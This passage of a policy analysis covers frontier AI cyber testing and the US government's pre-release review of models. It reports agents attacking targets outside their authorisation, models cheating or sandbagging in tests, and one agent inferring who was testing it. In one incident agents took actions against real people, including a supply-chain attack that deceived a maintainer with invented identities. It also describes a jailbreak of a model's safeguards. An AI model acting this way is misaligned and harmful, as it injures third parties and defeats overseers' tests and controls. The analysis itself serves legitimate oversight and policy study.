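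The 29.2% is hard to interpret because Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A critic could fairly say that the testers had not clearly ruled out the attacks. UK AISI anticipated part of this objection and rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. These attacks were less frequent but more worrying, because Astra is less likely to have misunderstood the rules.

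OpenAI got the opposite result in its own tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of numbers could be accurate, since a model's behaviour depends heavily on the task and the instructions. The disagreement is a good reason to have more than one tester and to avoid treating any single percentage as a property of the model.

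UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. A model that spots signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose to hide an ability. But a model that believes its victims are imaginary may attack more freely than it would attack real people, in which case the 29.2% figure would be too high.

It is difficult to keep a model from noticing that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described placing an AI agent in a sealed test environment, with countermeasures to hide where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute has also tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a dedicated exercise. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning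 for signs that it suspects a test, but OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond that reasoning.

Cheating also distorts scores, because a model that cheats unnoticed gets credit for a skill it may not have. UK AISI found that all five models in one study sometimes used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions in its cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Evaluators examine transcripts of the runs to catch cheating. A single run can be far too long for a person to read in full, so UK AISI has released software to help.

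Results also depend on which version of a model the evaluators tested. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. An agreement that gives a government access to each major new model could miss such a jump unless the developer also hands over later versions.

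### When the test itself causes an incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations. In 122 runs, the institute had set seven models a challenge on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them access to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

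UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

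Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. A Wilson interval would be misleading because it assumes independence.

The models had open internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. UK AISI put much of the blame on its own choices. It had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. It also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The activity went on for up to three days. Staff discovered it through general security monitoring and contained it within about an hour. They could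 not say for certain whether the agents understood that the targets were real.

OpenAI (2026) wrote that UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery. It also disclosed a separate case at Irregular, where a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Irregular paused the evaluations, and Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations too. A government that depends on voluntary access cannot test new models during such a pause, and the developer decides when the pause ends.

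UK AISI responded by tightening its control of internet access, introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described researchers having to reinvent their security protocols. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access.

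## How does the American pre-release review work?

The American review rests on section 3 of Executive Order 14409. On 2 June 2026, Trump gave three officials 60 days to create a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government their strongest models early. The officials were the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA). The order is public, but the test and the framework are not. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources.

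### What section 3 provides

The officials first had to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The Federal Register text contains neither the tests nor the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn how its own model scored.

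The NSA's director then makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. "Such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold or ruling on a particular model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean ruling on models, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. It probably means both, since no other clause names anyone to judge individual models.

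The Commerce secretary is not on that list, although his department houses CAISI. He has a say only at the design stage, through the director of NIST. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. The spy agencies seem to have won on the question of which models count.

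Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers cannot refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quoted his complaint that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. He is right about the order's text, but the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help. If a developer refused, the NSA could probably label its model only from second-hand information or after release, when it would be too late to ask for early access.

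Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The framework also includes rules for the government on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, permitted use and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the model).

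The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Breaking Defense describes the period as 30 days "prior to publication", which is accurate only if partners and the public get the model at the same time. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, 61 days before the public. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access and no length for the partner stage, so the government could get a model anywhere from a few days to several months before the public.

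Developers can also work with the government to select the trusted partners. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Section 3 gives no criteria for choosing partners and does not settle who decides if the developer and the government disagree. Section 2 offers a hint about the intended users, because it tells CISA to help provide covered frontier models, where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. (It also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.)

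Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement here anyway, because he invoked no existing statute and would otherwise have needed a new law from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that the section still creates what a mandatory scheme would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. That test would make a licence easier to run if Congress ever passed a law requiring one. Whether the current scheme is voluntary in practice depends on what else the government can do to a developer that refuses.

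A later clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If the NSA misjudges a model or lets its details leak, the developer cannot sue under the order, though it may have claims under other laws.

### How 90 days became 30

In May, Axios described a draft under which companies would share their models at least 90 days before public release, based on a readout of the draft that a second unnamed source confirmed. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported the period as up to 90 days. If Axios had the wording right, then besides reducing the number of days, the signed order turned a minimum into a maximum and counts back from the release to partners instead of the public release. In the example above, the draft would have required access by 3 August, 90 days before the public release, while the signed order allows it from 1 September, 61 days before.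 The lead time before public release therefore shrinks by less than two-thirds whenever partners get the model well ahead of the public.

Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else. Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because AI companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

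Sacks's claim is plausible for many releases but perhaps not for all. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after first using it internally, and many partners had the model for several weeks before the announcement. To give the government a full 30 days of access before the partners, Anthropic would have had to start before its own staff were using the model. On a schedule like that, a developer would have to give the government less than the full period or make the partners wait. The words "up to" allow a shorter period, but that would leave less time for the review.

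### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents, although the order classifies only the benchmark. The official argued that the White House did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

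White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Everything Axios then reported about its contents came from unnamed people, several of whom had been briefed on those meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" could cover more than the cyber abilities in the order, such as help with biological weapons, but the order provides only for a benchmark of cyber ability.

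The same sources said that during the 30 days, officials would limit which employees could use a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who had access. These precautions address an obvious worry for developers, that someone could steal the government's copy of an unreleased model. They also suggest that at least some models would be kept on government systems, although "stored" might refer to something less than the full weights. Defense One noted that "access" can mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving the model to test the security of classified networks.

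The sources said several officials would take part in the review, rather than a single office or agency. That is compatible with the order if the NSA's director decides and the others advise, but outsiders cannot tell how much the advice affects the decision.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a late version gives a more accurate picture of the released model, because a later version can be much stronger than an earlier one, as happened with Mythos Preview. But a developer planning to launch within a few weeks has little time to fix the problems testers find, and more reason to resist fixing them. Near-release testing is therefore better for warning defenders about upcoming capabilities than for making the model safer.

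### Why leave out open-weight models?

Axios's sources said that the framework excludes open models and rules out interpreting it to restrict them after release. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported that the White House had told major developers about the exclusion.

The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release is the last chance to hold back a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if officials drew the criteria narrowly, and the exclusion seems to be one of them.

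The administration's reasons are mostly economic and strategic. On the day the White House briefed the companies, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth". The administration argues that open models lower costs and let governments and firms use AI without sending sensitive information to a supplier. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already release increasingly capable open-weight models, so holding back an American one might do little to keep the capability from attackers. That last argument is good for American models that only match what China has released, but much weaker for one that is well ahead.

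An exemption could in theory tempt a developer to publish a model's weights to avoid the review, though this seems unlikely with its best model, since few companies would give away their most valuable product to save a month. CAISI could still test an open-weight model before release under a separate agreement with the developer.

Open-source developers also complain about being largely left out when White House officials previewed the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Even a developer whose models fall outside the rules would want to read them, because it might later build a closed model or bid to become a trusted partner.

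### How far can outsiders follow a model?

GPT-6 Astra is a natural test case because OpenAI released it a month after officials finished the framework. In the first step, the NSA's director would determine whether Astra crossed the agency's threshold. OpenAI placed the model at its own "critical" cyber level, so it would probably cross any sensible threshold, but the company and the NSA use separate standards. The second step, government access, could have taken place between OpenAI's first warning on 7 August and the start of the limited release 27 days later. That gap is equally consistent with a review of nearly the full length and with OpenAI using the time for its own precautions.

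On 27 August, a week before the release, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them or disclose whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully operational or that companies had begun supplying models through it. OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations, as section 3 envisages, but the dates and Kosiba's remarks do not show whether the NSA designated Astra, how long it had the model, or whether officials helped to choose the first users.

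More is publicly known about the earlier GPT-5.6, although OpenAI released it before the framework existed. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording suggests that OpenAI told officials who the partners were, but leaves open whether officials had picked any of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had been planning open access. Twelve days after the limited launch on 26 June, the administration was reported to have cleared a broad one.

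Section 3 does not describe what the government requested for GPT-5.6. The order provides for a period of government access before a partner release that the developer has already planned. Officials instead asked for a partner release that the developer had not planned, and the public had to wait for it to end.

### Changes up to December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, said it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents sharing them with foreign governments.

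Two newer initiatives operate alongside section 3. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about 1 February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will check the companies but have no reported role in checking the NSA's benchmark or its decisions.

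On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models, explain how he knew, or specify whether this happened under section 3, through CAISI's agreements or by informal request. If he is right, the review has gone well beyond the access that the order describes, and a rejection would be hard to reconcile with the disclaimer about preclearance unless the developers agreed to it.

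The government's requests may also extend to research. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause that work. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) carried an AFP account of a similar New York Times report, and the NSA did not immediately respond to that report. Section 3 does not cover pausing research.

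### Should the NSA both set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Without outside validation, it argues, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. A threshold set too low would put ordinary models through a pointless review, while one set too high, or a badly built test, would let a dangerous model through.

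Under the order, the Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmark, and the director must consult other officials before making a determination. But they all belong to the same administration, and the director does not need their agreement. The NSA also has its own interests, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones and may want a strong model for itself.

Tech Policy Press compares the arrangement unfavourably with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and independent experts can later examine. The comparison is a little unfair to the order as written, because a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, while an NSA designation can only lead to a voluntary review. If VandeHei's report of rejected models is accurate, the comparison is much stronger.

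Defenders of the NSA's role can cite its expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models and handle an encryption crisis. That is plausible for encryption but seems exaggerated for testing in general, given CAISI's record and the national laboratories CAISI can call on. The NSA's expertise is also a reason to have it run the tests, but does not explain why it should have the final say on whether they are any good.

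There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. Secret questions, like UK AISI's private challenges, stay out of models' training data. Publishing realistic tasks might also reveal which attack methods the NSA knows, or point to unfixed flaws. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

These arguments apply mostly to the questions and the threshold. Officials could still publish the general areas the benchmark covers, how many attempts a model gets, what tools and computing budget it has, and how often repeated tests agree. UK AISI publishes much of this for its own ranges. The American government may be moving toward publishing less. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office responded to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, outsiders will also lose the published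 results they might have compared with the NSA's judgements.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving independent assessors access to the secret material. It suggests using federally funded research and development centres, which are outside organisations that do research for government sponsors under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. These centres already have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies concerned. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

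This would help catch technical errors, such as a broken task or weak elicitation, but it would do less about the NSA's conflict of interest. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors and already has contracts with them. An assessor might hesitate to tell such an important client that its benchmark was poor. The extra step would also take time and resources, which the federation considers manageable. The assessors could limit the delay by checking the benchmark once or twice a year instead of reviewing each model within the 30 days.

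### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The second criticism is about favouritism. A company that gets a strong model early can fix its systems before its competitors can, and perhaps build products on the model. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of political abuse, in which an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. A more likely problem is that officials and developers pick large companies they already deal with, while a small water utility with worse defences never learns that it could have asked for access.

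The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish admission criteria based on an organisation's function. These might favour organisations that maintain widely used software or operate part of the power grid. Applicants could then see whether they qualified, and Congress or a journalist could ask why an organisation was admitted without meeting the criteria.

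The case for keeping the qualifications secret is much weaker than the case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a list of qualifications would reveal no hacking techniques or test answers. Withholding the partners' names is easier to justify, since thieves who wanted an unreleased model would know where to look. But Anthropic named eleven of its Mythos Preview partners on the day it announced the model.

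## What happens when a developer and the government disagree about a release?

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer offer the government early access, but it has no procedure for cases where officials want a model held back and the developer does not. Such a case came up on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's two newest models. The company took them offline for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI postponed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

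### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked hacking requests but also blocked many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

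By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

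The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned only a "national security threat". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. That was almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out, so the deadline seems to have been part of an informal demand, and Lutnick turned to the law when it failed.

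Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign employees at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all customers, including Americans. Some NSA analysts would also lose access to Mythos, Defense One reported.

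Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown took a larger role as the talks became more technical. A source told Axios that he could go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

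On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

The withdrawal had conditions. Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

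Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised "expanded early access" to the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised staff to work alongside government evaluators and computing capacity for their tests. Some of this continued existing work, but after the dispute the government had a promise of more advance access than before. It also got a change to the product, as Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding.

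### Why did the government act?

In his letter, Lutnick gave the general reason that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. More specific explanations come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. Besides the reports already mentioned, the main reports of these explanations are Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* and TechSpot's coverage.

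| Explanation | Who gives it | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon got round Fable 5's safeguards | Officials, in Axios; Anthropic accepts that this was the trigger | Anthropic calls the bypass minor |
| Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model | White House adviser David Sacks, in Nolan | A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that it never refused a fix |
| A China-linked group had gained access | Unnamed sources, in Semafor | Anthropic says officials never raised this |
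| Anthropic gave Mythos to partners that officials distrusted | The Washington Post, in Herrera and Nolan | A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off the firm in question |
| Anthropic launched without briefing the government | TechSpot | Sources close to Anthropic told Axios and Reuters the opposite |

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much the bypass gave access to. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the prompts essentially asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked what ordinary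 defenders would ask.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the material Amazon obtained was not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else someone trying harder could have produced with the same technique. According to Anthropic's post, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Whether Anthropic refused a delay depends on when officials asked for one. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company "to pause releasing the latest models", which suggests a request before the launch. But a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given notice of the date several times and nobody had objected. Axios' fuller account a day later put the officials' efforts on Friday, three days after Fable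 5's release, so they were probably asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. Both sides could be honestly describing the same calls. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow, and officials who wanted the model withdrawn may well have heard that as a refusal.

Little evidence suggests that Anthropic denied the government access. The company says that it, the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, though no named official has confirmed this. The government almost certainly did not get a 30-day review under the new order, which was only a week old and had no finished framework.

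Officials may have been ready to act before Amazon called. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, and the Post reported that this damaged trust. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified the firm as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, and SK Telecom denied any such ties. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

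Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the public may never learn which cause was decisive. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* he lists the Korean firm, the jailbreak and the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use as possible causes. The evidence best supports the view that Amazon's report was the trigger and that existing distrust made officials quick to assume the worst.

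### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 received a partial exemption. No published order required the limited launch. OpenAI described it as a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability within weeks. The company said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

Journalists reported that the government had more control over the choice of partners than OpenAI had acknowledged. The Star's *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) said that the government validated access client by client, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called the partners "government-approved".

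OpenAI was still in daily technical discussions with the government about the release in early July, and Axios reported the clearance on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had noticed how Anthropic was treated, and that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only. That is plausible, although OpenAI also had an ordinary interest in helping to design a process it would have to use later. The request did less damage than the order had because officials made it before the launch. It delayed access for new customers by twelve days but did not cut off people who had already built products on the model.

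### Which laws can stop a release?

Of the three main levers, only export-control law has taken a model off the market. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting civilian technology that could threaten national security. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", so the law could apply to a foreign engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco.

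Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip firms about particular buyers but had never sent one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a power to place interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies". The other is a rule about goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

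Export rules are hard to apply to Fable 5 because it never left Anthropic's control. A user abroad sends a prompt to a server and gets text back, but the weights do not move. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A pending bill would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the "export" would be the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself.

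The government's best argument is probably that some of a model's output, such as working attack code, could matter to national security when a foreign user receives it, wherever the server is. Mayer Brown treats this focus on output as the narrower reading of the letter. It would be easier to defend than a claim over every AI service, but it does not obviously justify a ban on foreigners who use the model to draft contracts.

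Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government on 23 June over the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calling the harm to its business "existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It argued that the directive went beyond what any statute allows. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise executive decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI also raised a free-speech objection, because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

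Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Rasser still called the law unsettled in late July. A company will usually prefer negotiating to going without its best product during a lawsuit, so the threat of a directive can work even if a court would eventually reject the directive.

Export controls have a practical limit. Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, and a developer that could verify its users' nationality and run the model without foreign staff could in principle have kept serving them.

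The Defense Production Act lets a president require firms to prioritise government orders for national defence and to supply information about their industry. Officials could plausibly use it to demand early reports on a model, as Biden did in 2023, or perhaps to make a developer serve the government before other customers, but it gives them no obvious power to forbid a public release. No court appears to have ruled on Biden's reporting requirement before Trump revoked it.

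The government can stop buying from a developer and tell its contractors to do the same, but it cannot use its purchasing power to compel anything directly. The administration took both steps against Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute, when it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. The ban did not keep Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 to the public.

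### Has a voluntary scheme become a licensing system?

None of these laws sets up a general system for approving AI models, and section 3 of the June order states that the order does not create one. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built one anyway, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the model can be released to the public.

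In June, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release, so that the government could first harden its own defences. OpenAI then waited for clearance. A person familiar with the events told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Lawyers at Spencer Fane reason that directives backed by criminal penalties produce the same compliance as a formal mandate.

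Defenders of the administration can answer that the disclaimer covers only its own section of the order. Congress granted the export-control power separately, years earlier, so using it did not legally break Trump's promise. They can also say that Anthropic needed no licence to launch Fable 5. Officials imposed export controls after the launch, over a specific report, and lifted them within three weeks, which looks more like a product recall than a licensing system. Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly", and other officials called the controls a last resort.

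The recall comparison fits Fable 5 but not GPT-5.6, where the government intervened before the public launch and the developer waited for permission. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. VandeHei's report of rejected models, if confirmed, would strongly support describing the arrangement as licensing. That description seems roughly right for the few models with the strongest cyber abilities, whose developers would take a serious risk by ignoring a government request. There is much less evidence that ordinary models need anyone's approval.

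The security case for such a power is reasonable. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws, attackers could do lasting damage while experts are still arguing about a jailbreak. An official said Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government's national security systems were stronger, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not share with Anthropic. But they reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

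In the statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is consistent with its long-held position, though rules that bind every developer would also bind its competitors. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

Several outside critics take a similar position. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight and calls the June action "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Rasser's main complaint is that officials had nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He proposes steps in between:

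- for a narrow jailbreak, a patch and monitoring
- for a moderate increase in what attackers can do, narrower access and more logging
- for a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards, temporary restrictions
- for an acute threat, an emergency order, which an independent body would have to back with written findings within 30 days

If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is right, Fable 5 would have been on the first step of Rasser's scheme, and Anthropic could have kept it online while training the new classifier. The scheme needs an evaluator that can check a claim within 72 hours. Rasser would build it around CAISI, which he says has only about 30 staff. Congress would also have to create the emergency power, and several bills on the subject are pending.

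Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government about future models. The voluntary agreements depend on that openness. Anthropic responded to the directive by promising officials more access, but it was negotiating for the return of its best models at the time. A developer that has not yet told the government about a worrying test result may decide to withhold it.

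## What early view do other governments get?

Governments outside Washington get an early view of AI models either by passing laws that make developers report to them, as the European Union, China and several US states have done, or by asking for access that developers can refuse, as Britain does. The laws mostly produce notices and documents, while Britain has usually had access to the models themselves. In September 2026, however, it emerged that the White House could interrupt Britain's access just by asking two companies.

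### The European Union's reporting duties

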